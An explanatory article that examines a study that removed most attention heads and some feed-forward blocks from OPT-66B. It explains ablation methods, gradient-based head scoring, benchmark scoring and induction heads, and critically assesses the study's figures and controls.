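# Removing most attention heads from OPT-66B and other large language models

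## Attention heads, feed-forward blocks and few-shot prompts

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text. Nearly all are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which work in parallel to move information between token positions, and one feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. In December 2022, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues reported in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* that they could remove about 70% of the attention heads in OPT-66B with little loss of accuracy on 14 language tasks. Interpreting this result requires knowing what a head does, what removing one involves, and how a benchmark turns a model's probabilities into a score.

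### One layer of OPT-66B

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a series of Meta AI models that roughly match the sizes and performance of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Meta published the weights of every model up to 66 billion parameters and offered the largest, with 175 billion, to researchers on request. Hugging Face's model card for OPT dates the release to 3 May 2022. OPT-66B was pretrained to continue text, most of it English, and was not later trained to follow instructions. Bansal and colleagues chose it because it was the largest model of its type with public weights when they ran their experiments.

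The paper's example prompt is "dogs → bark, lions → roar, ducks →". OPT-66B splits this into tokens and represents each token by a list of 9,216 numbers. This list, the running representation, passes through 64 layers, each of which adds something to it.

The layer's 72 attention heads act first. Each head multiplies the representation at every position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value, each 128 numbers long. To compute its output at the last arrow in the prompt, a head takes the dot product of the arrow's query with the key of every position up to and including the arrow. It divides these products by the square root of 128 and uses the softmax function to convert them into weights that sum to one. The head's output at the arrow is the weighted average of the values. If a head put most of its weight on "roar", the arrow's position would receive mostly information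 from "roar". Positions to the right of the arrow get no weight, so the model cannot look ahead.

The 72 outputs, laid end to end, make 9,216 numbers again. An output matrix mixes them, and the layer adds the result to the running representation. Then the feed-forward block takes each position on its own, widens its 9,216 numbers to 36,864, sets the negative ones to zero, projects the rest back down to 9,216 and adds that too. With z for the representation that enters the layer, the whole computation is two lines:

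t = z + Attention(Norm(z))

z′ = t + FeedForward(t)

Norm rescales the numbers to keep them in a workable range, and the feed-forward block begins with its own Norm. After the last layer, a matrix converts the representation at the arrow into a probability for each of the 50,272 tokens in the vocabulary, and ideally "quack" gets the highest. Both lines are additions, so a layer that loses a part still passes on whatever earlier layers have added.

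OPT-66B has 64 layers of 72 attention heads, or 4,608 heads in total. Bansal and colleagues count 21.7 billion parameters in these heads, including the output matrices, which is about 4.7 million per head. The 64 feed-forward blocks hold 43.4 billion parameters, or nearly 680 million each, so one block is as large as 144 heads, or two full layers of them. Removing a given percentage of heads therefore removes half as many parameters as removing the same percentage of blocks. Removing every head would leave about two thirds of the model's parameters.

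### Switching a component off

To remove a head, Bansal and colleagues set its output to zero before the output matrix mixes it with the others. In the row of 9,216 numbers, 128 become zeros, and the other 71 heads of the layer work as before. The head's three matrices and the 128 rows of the output matrix that multiplied its output now have no effect, so an engineer can delete them to save memory. To remove a feed-forward block, Bansal and colleagues set its whole output to zero. The second line above becomes z′ = t, and each position goes on to the next layer as the heads left it. They did not retrain the model after removing heads or blocks.

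Interpretability researchers call this zero ablation. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces its use on heads to Michel and colleagues' 2019 study of BERT, an earlier language model with 144 heads, most of which turned out to contribute little. The usual alternative is mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes a separate average for each token position over 20,000 samples.

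Zero ablation and mean ablation can lead to different conclusions about the same head. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into a constant part and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the varying one. Suppose a head adds 100 to the running representation on every input. It carries no information about the prompt, but the later layers were trained with that 100 in place, so zeroing the head could badly hurt the model. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) borrows this example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and applies mean ablation to a model that predicts number sequences. Replacing the first-layer heads' outputs with their averages raised the error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, so those outputs hardly depended on the input.

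Zero ablation is thus the harsher test. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a cut-down model had to keep more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation to perform well. The paper's explanation is that zeroing even an irrelevant component can push later layers into states that did not occur in training. This mostly supports the OPT-66B result, because a lenient way of removing heads did not inflate the 70% figure, though something else might have. However, zeroing may exaggerate the importance of the heads that did seem to matter, since some of the drop in performance may come from a missing constant rather than from missing information.

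The size of the gap in practice probably depends on the heads removed. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared zero and mean ablation on the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B, a newer and smaller Meta model, that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Zero ablation reduced performance by 40.6% and mean ablation by 36.3%, with standard deviations of about 6, so the difference is well within the noise. That agreement may not carry over to removing 70% of the heads in OPT-66B, which is about three thousand heads.

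### Prompts with and without solved examples

A pretrained model like OPT-66B only continues text, so the prompt has to make the task clear. A zero-shot prompt does this with an instruction or a suggestive format and no solved examples:

```
Name the sound that the animal makes.
ducks →
```

A five-shot prompt puts five solved examples in front of the question:

```
dogs → bark
lions → roar
cats → meow
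cows → moo
horses → neigh
ducks →
```

The weights stay the same in both cases, so whatever the model gains from the five examples, it gains while processing the prompt and does not retain afterwards. The solved examples also give the heads earlier text to draw on. Induction heads specialise in using such text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and attending to what followed it.

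In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used "in-context learning" to cover zero-shot prompts with no examples, one-shot prompts with one, and few-shot prompts with as many as fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100. Bansal and colleagues also count all three as in-context learning, but their few-shot prompts have only five examples.

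*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, notes that zero-shot learning involves no learning process in the traditional sense. This is partly a question of wording, but it affects what the OPT-66B scores can show. A zero-shot prompt contains no examples, so the score measures what the model brings from its training. If that score stays about the same after most heads are removed, it is not evidence about whether the model can still learn a task from examples. The one-shot and five-shot scores are more direct evidence of that ability, but they don't isolate it. Brown and colleagues leave open whether a model given examples learns a new task or recognises one from its training.

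### Turning probabilities into a score

Bansal and colleagues report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, and they measure it with a modified version of the lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used software package from the research group EleutherAI. On a multiple-choice question, the model never writes an answer. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, who develop the package, set out the procedure. The software appends one answer option to the question and runs the model over the combined text. It reads off the probability that the model gave to each token of the option, given everything before that token, and adds up the logarithms:

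log P(option | question) = Σ log p(tokenᵢ | question, earlier tokens of the option)

It does the same for every option, and the one with the highest total counts as the model's answer.

Total log-probabilities favour short options because each extra token lowers the sum. In an invented question about what keeps a person warm at night, the option "snow" might be one token with log-probability −2.0, and "a wool blanket" three tokens with log-probabilities −0.9, −0.8 and −0.7, for a total of −2.4. "Snow" has the higher total, but "a wool blanket" has the higher average per token, at −0.8 against −2.0. Brown and colleagues divided the total by the number of tokens on most tasks. On a few, including the science-question sets ARC and OpenBookQA, they compared each option's probability with its probability after a bare "Answer:", which corrects for options that are likely whatever the question.

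The question format also affects scores. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the options are full answer texts. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the options as A to D, and the model chooses a letter. Biderman and colleagues tested both formats zero-shot on the harder half of ARC, where guessing scores about 25%. Mistral-7B, from 2023, scored 50.1% with cloze prompts and 72.4% with lettered ones. GPT-NeoX-20B, from the same year as OPT-66B, fell from 38.0% with cloze prompts to 26.6% with lettered ones.

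That last figure shows why accuracy can be misleading when parts of a model are removed. A model that is already guessing has almost no accuracy to lose, so under the lettered format nearly every head of GPT-NeoX-20B might have looked dispensable. OPT models have the same problem on some tasks. Zhang and colleagues observed that on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and WSC, a pronoun-resolution test, both OPT and GPT-3 scored about as well as always giving the most common answer. Small test sets also add noise. CB, another of the 14 tasks, has 56 validation examples, so a single question changes the accuracy by almost two points.

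Accuracy also scores each answer as either right or wrong. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* that, during training, the probability of the right answer can rise steadily without improving accuracy until it exceeds that of every other option. The reverse should hold when heads are removed. If the right option is much more probable than the next most likely one, removing heads can close most of that gap without changing the answer.

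Perplexity does not have this blind spot. It rates the model on running text, with no options and no right answer beyond the token that in fact came next. The evaluator takes the log-probability of every token given the text before it, averages, flips the sign and exponentiates:

perplexity = exp(−average log p(token | preceding text))

Lower perplexity is better. GPT-3's score of 20.5 on the Penn Treebank, an old collection of newspaper text, means that it was on average about as uncertain as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Because every token counts, perplexity reflects small losses of confidence that don't change a multiple-choice score. Biderman and colleagues note that comparisons are less reliable between models that split text into tokens differently, but this doesn't affect comparisons of one model before and after some of its heads are removed.

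Free generation requires more of a model than either measure. The model writes its answer token by token, each token becomes part of the input for the next, and a program then extracts the answer and checks it against the correct one. An early mistake can spoil the rest, whereas in multiple-choice scoring the software supplies the finished option and the model only has to rate it. Biderman and colleagues warn that likelihood scores do not directly assess whether a model can produce coherent text. Even the full OPT-66B was not strong at this. In the model card's example, the prompt "Hello, I am conscious and" yields "I am here", followed by almost the same sentence again. A version without most of its heads might still rank answer options about as well as the original but write considerably worse.

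## Removing the lowest-ranked heads and feed-forward blocks from OPT-66B

Bansal and colleagues scored the importance of every attention head and feed-forward block in OPT-66B, then removed them starting with the lowest-scoring, re-testing the model as they went. They did this for 14 tasks with zero, one and five solved examples in the prompt, for a total of 42 combinations. They scored blocks and heads differently because the most direct scoring method was too slow for the heads.

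### Scoring a block by deleting it

The direct way is to delete a component, run the task again and see how much accuracy falls:

importance of block b = accuracy of the full model − accuracy without b

Bansal and colleagues define a block's oracle score for a task as the accuracy the model loses on that task when the block is removed. If accuracy falls from 74% to 71%, the score is 3 points. A score near zero means that removing the block barely changes accuracy, and a negative score means the model does better without it.

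Each score requires one full run of the task. Scoring 64 blocks on 42 combinations of task and prompt takes 2,688 runs, which was feasible. Scoring 4,608 heads the same way would have taken 193,536 runs of a 66-billion-parameter model, which they ruled out as infeasible. Their released code, Amazon's *llm interpret*, has a setting that switches off a single chosen head, but according to a comment beside it, they used it only on OPT-125M, the smallest model in the series.

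### Estimating a head's score from gradients

To estimate the model's error without a given head, they used a shortcut from *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019). The head's output is multiplied by a number, which is 1 when the head works normally and 0 when it is removed. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives the slope of the error at 1 without changing the multiplier. Extending that slope in a straight line to 0 gives the estimate.

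The error here is the loss L, the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the correct answer:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(answer tokenⱼ | prompt, earlier answer tokens)

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. Write A for the head's output and ∂L/∂A for the gradient of the loss with respect to it. By the chain rule, the slope at the dial's normal setting is the dot product of the two, so

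L without the head − L with the head ≈ −A · ∂L/∂A

and the head's importance is the average size of that quantity over many examples:

importance of head h = average of |A · ∂L/∂A|

Suppose a head's output were two numbers, 2 and −1, with loss gradients of 0.1 and 0.3. The dot product is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so removing the head should raise the loss by about 0.1, and the head scores 0.1 on this example. In OPT-66B, each head outputs 128 numbers at every token position, but the arithmetic is the same.

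The method is attractive because it takes little compute. One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give the scores of all 4,608 heads for a batch of examples. The released code uses at most 2,500 examples per task, so each of the 42 combinations needs one small run instead of a separate run for each head.

Michel and colleagues introduced this score for two older kinds of model, a translation model with 6 layers and 16 heads per attention layer, and versions of BERT fine-tuned for particular tasks. They removed heads in order of score, 10% at a time. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads, 40% of BERT's on a sentence-inference task, and up to 60% of BERT's on a sentiment task before performance dropped noticeably. Beyond those points it dropped sharply. The 70% removed from OPT-66B is higher than any of their results, although OPT-66B had no task-specific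 training and BERT did.

The gradient ordering was faster to compute than an ordering based on deleting one head at a time and measuring the damage, as expected, but it also gave better results. This is a little surprising, since the gradient only approximates what the direct test measures. One plausible reason is that deleting a head often changes no answers, which leaves many heads tied on accuracy, whereas the loss changes with even small shifts in probability.

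Bansal and colleagues modified the 2019 method of Michel and colleagues, who rescaled the scores within each layer before comparing heads across layers. The OPT-66B code compares otherwise raw scores across layers after dividing those in the last layer by the number of answer tokens and those in all other layers by the number of tokens in the whole text. On a task with a long passage and a one-word answer, this moves the last layer's 72 heads far up the ranking. They make up only 1.6% of the heads, so the effect on the removal curves is probably small.

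### The 14 tasks

The tasks are listed below. The number of answer options in each task determines the score a model would get by guessing.

| Task | What the model has to do | Options |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | answer school science questions | usually 4 |
| ARC Challenge | answer science questions that two simple lookup methods got wrong | usually 4 |
| OpenBookQA | combine an elementary science fact with general knowledge | 4 |
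| HellaSwag | choose the most plausible ending for a short description | 4 |
| PIQA | choose the better way to do an everyday physical task | 2 |
| Winogrande | choose which of two candidates fills a blank in a sentence | 2 |
| BoolQ | answer a yes/no question about a passage | 2 |
| CB | say whether a statement is true, false or neither, given a text | 3 |
| COPA | choose the likelier cause or effect of an event | 2 |
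| MultiRC | judge each candidate answer to a question about a paragraph | yes or no for each |
| ReCoRD | fill a gap in a statement with a name from a passage | varies |
| RTE | say whether a statement follows from a text | 2 |
| WiC | say whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 2 |
| WSC | say whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 2 |

The last eight, from BoolQ down, come from SuperGLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. Two further datasets, MathQA (maths word problems) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), served only to check whether a ranking computed on the 14 tasks carries over to other tasks.

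### Rank once, then remove 10% at a time

For each task and each number of solved examples, Bansal and colleagues ranked all 4,608 heads by importance. They removed the heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important, and measured accuracy after each step until 90% were gone. They did the same with the 64 feed-forward blocks. Removing heads one at a time would have located the breaking point more precisely, but they judged that evaluating the model after each removal would take too much computation. The 70% figure is therefore precise only to within one step, or about 460 heads.

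The paper computes every score on the intact model and doesn't update the order as it removes components, although its term for this, "iterative pruning", could suggest otherwise.

The ranking was specific to the task and the prompt, so the heads removed for PIQA with one solved example were not exactly those removed for BoolQ with five. The curves behind the 70% figure therefore describe 42 differently trimmed versions of OPT-66B, not a single trimmed model that performs well on all 14 tasks. The rankings overlap between tasks, so one shared ranking may work nearly as well, but these curves do not show that.

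### Heads alone

Average accuracy over the 14 tasks barely changed until about 70% of the heads had been removed. At that point the model had lost 3,225 heads and kept 1,383, an average of about 22 of the original 72 per layer. The remaining heads were spread unevenly because the highest-scoring heads were mostly in the middle layers.

On most individual tasks, accuracy also stayed fairly flat until a large share of the heads had been removed. WSC and CB were exceptions, as their zero-shot accuracy rose after 70% of the heads were removed. MultiRC was unusual because its accuracy was low for both the full model and the trimmed ones, so it could not fall much.

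### Feed-forward blocks alone

OPT-66B could spare a much smaller share of its feed-forward blocks than of its attention heads. With zero-shot prompts, average accuracy held until about 20% of the blocks were removed, and accuracy on PIQA, Winogrande and RTE held until 30%. With one or five solved examples in the prompt, accuracy began to fall sharply after 10%. The abstract gives the 20% figure without mentioning the prompt, and the introduction applies it to both zero-shot and few-shot prompts, but in the detailed results it holds only for zero-shot prompts.

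Twenty per cent of 64 blocks is 12.8, which the code rounds down to 12. Bansal and colleagues also deleted blocks one at a time, with zero or one solved example in the prompt. Removing any single block from the first 30 layers left accuracy about the same or better on the vast majority of tasks, and the important blocks were mostly in layers 31 and above. But when blocks were removed together, the model's average accuracy started to fall after it had lost about 12.

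Michel and colleagues saw the same thing in their translation model. Only 8 of the 96 heads in one part of the model made a statistically significant difference when removed alone, and removing half of those 8 improved the translations. Even so, they could remove only about 20% of the model's heads together. *Causal Head Gating*, a 2025 paper on interpreting heads, offers a general reason for such results: what one component does depends on the others, which makes a large model's behaviour hard to predict from its parts. If two blocks do overlapping work, the model can lose either one, but not both, without harm.

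The 70% and 20% figures are not enough to conclude that feed-forward blocks matter three or four times as much as heads. The gap is narrower by parameter count, since the 12 blocks hold about 8.1 billion parameters and the 3,225 heads hold about 15.2 billion. The two rankings also came from different methods. The blocks were ranked by deleting each one and measuring the effect, which did worse than ranking by gradients in the 2019 experiments, so a better ranking might allow more blocks to be removed. Nobody scored heads and blocks in OPT-66B in the same way, so it's hard to say how much of the gap is due to the method.

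### Heads and blocks together

Removing attention heads and feed-forward blocks together hurt performance more than removing either alone. The table gives the combinations that Bansal and colleagues highlighted. The component counts are computed from the percentages and the rounding in the code.

| Solved examples in the prompt | Heads removed | Blocks removed | Parameters removed | Fall in average accuracy |
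|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% (3,225) | 20% (12) | 23.3 billion (35% of the model) | 5 points |
| 1 | 70% (3,225) | 10% (6) | 19.3 billion (29%) | 6 points |
| 5 | 60% (2,764) | 20% (12) | 21.2 billion (32%) | 4 points |

The paper describes the zero-shot drop as "a mere 5%" and concludes that the breaking points moved by at most 10 percentage points compared with removing heads or feed-forward blocks alone. This fairly describes where the curves bend, but it is less clear that the loss is small, because that depends on how the average behaves.

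It is also unclear which ranking the joint-removal experiment used. According to the figure's caption, the order came from scores averaged over all 14 tasks, whereas the curves for heads alone and blocks alone used each task's own scores. But the example command for joint removal in the code loads the scores for PIQA alone. If the caption is right, some of the extra loss may come from the shared ranking rather than from removing heads and blocks together. The joint result would also arguably be more useful than the separate ones, because it describes one trimmed model per prompt type instead of 14.

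### How many parameters that is

The heads hold 21.7 billion parameters, so removing 70% of them removes 15.2 billion, about 23% of the model. The paper gives 15.7 billion, which would be 72% of the heads' parameters. Amazon Science repeats that figure in *Do large language models really need all those layers*, its summary for the paper's conference presentation in 2023. The paper doesn't show the calculation, and an arithmetic error seems the most likely explanation.

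The figure for blocks is slightly off too. The paper gives 8.5 billion parameters for 20% of the blocks, but 20% of 43.4 billion is 8.7 billion, and the 12 whole blocks that the code removes hold 8.1 billion. None of these differences affects the finding, but 15.2 billion is the better figure to quote for the heads.

The experiment did not make the model smaller or faster, because the code keeps all the weights in memory and multiplies the output of the chosen components by zero. Michel and colleagues did delete half of BERT's heads, and the model ran up to 17.5% faster when it processed many inputs at once, with almost no gain on one input at a time.

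### What an average over 14 tasks can hide

How much a 5-point drop in accuracy matters depends on how far the full model scored above chance. Suppose the full model scores 70% on a two-option task and the trimmed model scores 65%. Guessing would score 50%, so the margin over chance falls from 20 points to 15, a loss of a quarter. On a four-option task, where guessing would score 25%, a drop from 85% to 80% would remove only a twelfth of the 60-point margin. These scores are invented, but the issue is real because 7 of the 14 tasks have exactly two options, and Bansal and colleagues report drops in raw accuracy points without adjusting for chance.

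Gains on some tasks can also cancel losses on others in the average. If WSC and CB each rose by 7 points (also an invented figure), the other 12 tasks could each lose more than a point without changing the average. CB has 56 validation examples, so 7 points is about four questions, but those four affect the average as much as hundreds of questions would in a larger test set.

The per-task curves help with this, and they mostly match the average. The joint-removal experiment is harder to judge because the paper reports only its average. A 5-point average drop could mean that every task lost about 5 points, or that four tasks lost 17 or 18 points each and the other ten lost nothing. These two cases would lead to quite different conclusions about what the removed parts were doing.

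### Why one block can move a score by 20 points

Removing a single one of the 64 feed-forward blocks could raise or lower accuracy on WSC or MultiRC by as much as 20 points. Bansal and colleagues suggest that harder tasks such as MultiRC, which has long texts, might depend on specific blocks to process them, but they leave the question for later work.

Passage length can't fully explain this, because WSC passages are short. Another possible explanation is that these tasks use the same two answer words for every question. On WSC and MultiRC, the code compares the probability of an answer ending in "yes" with the probability of one ending in "no". If a block adds a small, constant bias towards "yes", and the two probabilities are close on most questions, removing the block flips many answers at once. Accuracy then jumps or falls depending on how many of the correct answers are "yes". On HellaSwag,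 the options are different sentences for every question, so a constant bias towards one word has much less effect.

This would also explain why removing heads improved WSC, where OPT scores little better than always giving the most common answer. A change in the model's tilt toward one answer matters most in such cases. CB is similar, with "True", "False" and "Neither" as its fixed answers. The explanation is untested. Checking it would require knowing how often the model answered "yes" before and after the removal, which the paper does not report.

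If the tilt explanation is right, the improvements on WSC and CB are closer to large random fluctuations than to evidence that the removed heads had been hurting performance.

### Which examples produced the scores

A ranking can look better than it is if researchers test it on the same examples they used to build it. For instance, a head might seem unimportant for 56 particular questions by luck, and removing it would do no harm on those questions but some harm on others.

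The head scores avoid this problem because the released code computes them on a task's training examples wherever the task has a training set. The code measures accuracy on test questions for ARC and OpenBookQA, and on validation questions for HellaSwag, PIQA and the eight SuperGLUE tasks. It also fixes the random seed used to pick the solved examples, so the full model and the trimmed models get the same prompts.

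According to the instructions in Amazon's repository, each block's score comes from the ordinary evaluation run, on the same questions that later measure how well the model does without the lowest-ranked blocks. The head scores don't have this overlap, a difference the paper doesn't mention. The overlap probably makes the 20% figure for blocks somewhat too high. On CB, for example, a block's score can only change in steps of one question, so the order of many blocks must depend on the model's answers to one or two questions, and those same questions then test the order.

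The size of this effect in OPT-66B is unknown. Michel and colleagues had the same issue in a different experiment, where they kept only the best head in a layer. In the translation model's worst-affected layer, this lowered BLEU, a standard translation score, by 13.6 points when they chose and tested the head on the same sentences, and by 18.9 points when they chose it on one set and tested it on another. The two test sets differed, so the choice of head may not account for the whole gap. For BERT, the results hardly changed.

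The code also keeps only the WSC training examples whose answer is "yes", following the format of the GPT-3 paper. The heads' WSC scores therefore measure how much each head affects the probability of "yes" when "yes" is correct. A head that mainly helps the model recognise that the answer is "no" could easily rank near the bottom. The solved examples in the one-shot and five-shot WSC prompts come from the same filtered set, so their answers are all "yes".

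### No comparison with random removal

The paper reports no experiment that removed 70% of the heads at random. The code that switches heads off can remove either a percentage of heads from the bottom of a ranking or a single chosen head. It has no option for removing heads at random or starting with the most important ones, though a user could do either by supplying an altered file of scores.

The claim that OPT-66B can lose 70% of its heads on these tasks doesn't need a random control, since the accuracy measurements show it directly. But Bansal and colleagues also claim that the scores pick out a "core nucleus" of heads that matter for in-context learning, and that claim does need one. If removing heads at random did nearly as well, the scores would be a poor guide to which heads matter, and the flat curves would mostly reflect how many heads the model can lose on these tasks, whichever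 ones are removed. If random removal made accuracy collapse at 20% or 30%, the flat curves would be mostly due to the ranking.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the order matters. Removing 70% of the heads using the zero-shot ranking for ReCoRD sharply reduced accuracy on COPA and Winogrande, while using each task's own ranking preserved it. Up to 50%, the choice of ranking made almost no difference on the three tasks compared. That could mean that the rankings agree about the bottom half, or that removing half the heads does little harm whichever ones are chosen. Removing heads at random as a control would have distinguished these possibilities, and would have taken only a few more evaluation runs.

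### Why a fixed ranking probably understates what can go

Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is greedy and that they did not aim to find the best way to prune. They cite Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), who showed that greedy removal underestimates how much can be removed, and Halabi, Srinivas and Lacoste-Julien (2022), who account for the need to recompute the scores after each removal.

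The problem comes from heads that back each other up. Suppose two heads each add 5 to the log-odds of the right answer over a single wrong one. Together they add 10, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99995. Removing either head lowers this only to 0.993, but removing both lowers it to 0.5. Each head looks nearly useless in the intact model, so both rank near the bottom of the list, and pruning by a fixed ranking removes both.

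If the researchers recomputed the scores after removing the first head, the second would score much higher, and they would keep it. They could then remove some other head that had become useless. For example, a head in layer 40 may only process information that a head in layer 20 supplies. Removing the layer 20 head makes the layer 40 head useless, but a fixed ranking still gives it the high score it had when both were present.

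Both kinds of error make the model break down sooner than necessary. A poor ranking cannot make a damaged model answer held-out questions correctly, so the 70% figure for heads is best read as a lower bound on the share that could be removed from OPT-66B while keeping these scores. This reasoning is less secure for the feed-forward blocks, because the ranking and the test used the same questions.

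### What a gradient estimate can miss

The two backup heads also illustrate the main weakness of the gradient score. The gradient is the slope of the loss at the model's current state. When the model is almost certain of the right answer, the loss is nearly flat there, so every head that contributes to the answer gets a tiny score. In the example, the estimated rise in loss from removing one head is about 0.0002, but the true rise is about 0.007, roughly 30 times as much. Removing both heads raises the loss by 0.69, while the two estimates add up to 0.0005. Easy questions, on which the model is confident, therefore contribute very little to the ranking.

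Taking the absolute value causes a different problem, because a head that makes the right answer less likely gets the same score as a head that makes it equally more likely. The procedure therefore protects strongly harmful heads along with strongly helpful ones. Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial, because without it the score of a head that helps on some examples and hurts on others would average out to zero. The code for OPT-66B also takes the absolute value at every token position before summing, so help at one position can't cancel harm at another. Its score for feed-forward blocks keeps its sign, so the procedure removes harmful blocks first.

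The gradient score also depends only on the correct answer, but accuracy depends on how the correct answer compares with the wrong ones. A head that raises the probability of every option equally would get a high score, even though removing it would change no answers. A head that keeps a wrong option's probability low, but is active only while the model reads that option, would get no score.

On some tasks the mismatch is larger. For MultiRC, the code treats the candidate answer, the words "Is the answer correct?" and the final "yes" or "no" together as the answer. Only the last word decides the result, but the loss averages over all of them, so the MultiRC ranking largely reflects how much each head helps to predict ordinary text. ReCoRD has a similar problem, because its options are whole sentences that differ only in one name. This may help explain why the ranking averaged over all tasks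 did better on ReCoRD at the 70% mark than ReCoRD's own ranking, a result that Bansal and colleagues call surprising.

All this makes the gradient score a fairly crude guide, but it was still enough to identify 3,225 heads that were not needed for these tasks. A better score would presumably identify more.

### Damage from the removal method itself

Zero ablation also removes each head's constant output, so some of the loss beyond 70% may come from the method rather than from missing information. The effect may be negligible for one head, but this experiment removed more than three thousand at once.

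Removal also changes the size of the running representation, so later layers receive a larger or smaller one than they did in training. The Norm step before each head layer and block corrects the overall scale but can't restore the balance between the parts. If the heads contribute less than before, the blocks and the original token make up a larger share of the total.

*High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) removes heads from four newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma2-9B, and rescales the representation afterwards to compensate. Across 27 tasks, the method did significantly better with rescaling than without it. Bansal and colleagues did not rescale, so rescaling could have prevented part of the decline they measured past the 70% mark. But the newer models differ from OPT-66B in size and training, and nobody seems to have tried rescaling on OPT-66B itself.

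## The heads that cannot be removed

Removing 70% of OPT-66B's heads left 1,383 for each task. If the model has a core group of heads, as the paper suggests, those 1,383 should be largely the same across tasks, and the model should depend on them in particular. Bansal and colleagues looked for overlap by comparing their head rankings. Other researchers have since tested dependence directly in newer models by removing only a chosen group of heads.

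### How similar the OPT-66B rankings are

The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings put the heads in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. When the task stayed the same and only the number of solved examples changed, the correlation averaged 0.39 between zero-shot and one-shot prompts, 0.37 between zero-shot and five-shot, and 0.41 between one-shot and five-shot.

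The three correlations differ by only 0.02 to 0.04, and they vary between tasks by about 0.03. If OPT-66B had a separate group of heads for learning from examples, the one-shot and five-shot rankings should resemble each other much more than either resembles the zero-shot ranking. The highest-ranked heads therefore seem to be mostly ones that matter for a task whether or not the prompt contains examples. Sampling noise probably lowers all three correlations, but the paper does not report how well two rankings of the same task agree when they come from different examples.

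The head rankings for every pair of tasks were positively correlated, with a p-value below 0.01. With 4,608 heads, even a correlation of about 0.04 would meet that threshold. ReCoRD, the task of filling a gap with a name from a passage, was the outlier. Its zero-shot ranking had a correlation of only 0.13 with those of COPA (causes and effects) and Winogrande (filling a blank). Yet the top 30% of heads for ReCoRD overlapped by 71% with COPA's top 30% and by 76% with Winogrande's, compared with the 30% expected by chance. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the heads ReCoRD needs are also important for the other two tasks.

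These numbers are hard to reconcile. If two rankings shared 71% of their top 30% and were otherwise in random order, their correlation would be about 0.37. With a 76% overlap, it would be about 0.41. A correlation of 0.13 requires something odd, such as heads near the top for one task ranking at the very bottom for the other. Alternatively, one of the figures may be wrong. The paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

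Removing heads by ReCoRD's ranking worked for COPA and Winogrande up to 50% and failed at 70%, by which point about 400 of COPA's top 1,383 heads and about 330 of Winogrande's were gone. So swapping a few hundred heads for others turned a flat accuracy curve into a steep fall. This is probably the paper's best evidence that particular heads matter and that the model can't make do with just any 30% of its heads. The effect was weaker with one solved example in the prompt and disappeared with five, which Bansal and colleagues take as a sign that the important heads converge across tasks as the prompt gets longer.

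The researchers also tested a ranking pooled over all 14 tasks on two tasks outside that set, MathQA and LAMBADA. On MathQA, accuracy stayed within 1 to 2 points of the accuracy with MathQA's own ranking, though this would mean little if OPT-66B was close to guessing on those problems. On LAMBADA, the pooled ranking did noticeably worse than LAMBADA's own. LAMBADA has no answer options, which makes it less like the 14 tasks than MathQA is.

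### Induction scores in OPT-66B

If a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later contains "Marie" again, an induction head at the second "Marie" attends to "Curie" and makes the model more likely to predict it as the next word. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that such heads are responsible for much of in-context learning.

Bansal and colleagues scored every head in OPT-66B for this behaviour on random token sequences, each repeated four times, so that the model could not rely on memorisation. The prefix-matching score is a head's average attention from each token to the tokens that followed earlier copies of it. The copying score measures how much the head raises the probability of the token it attends to most. A small group of heads, all in layer 31 or above, scored highly on prefix matching.

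Removing the 20% least important heads left most of the model's total prefix-matching score intact, and the score fell steeply only after 40% of heads were removed. The total copying score fell steadily from the start. Heads that do prefix matching are therefore more common among the important heads. But accuracy stayed flat until 70% of heads were removed, so the model could apparently lose a good part of its prefix-matching ability without giving more wrong answers.

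This is only an overlap between two sets of scores. Crosbie and Shutova (2024) point out in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* that the overlap does not measure what induction heads contribute to performance. Measuring that requires removing the heads.

### Induction heads and function vector heads

Copying an earlier answer does not always help. In the prompt "dogs → bark, lions → roar, ducks →", copying gives "bark" or "roar", which are both wrong. The model needs something more like the instruction "name the animal's sound". A function vector head provides this kind of signal. Its output contains a compact representation of the task, and adding that output to a prompt without useful examples can make the model do the task.

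Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models from 2023 or earlier, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. To compute the induction score, they fed each model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice in a row. They then measured how strongly each head attended from a token in the second copy to the token that came right after it in the first copy.

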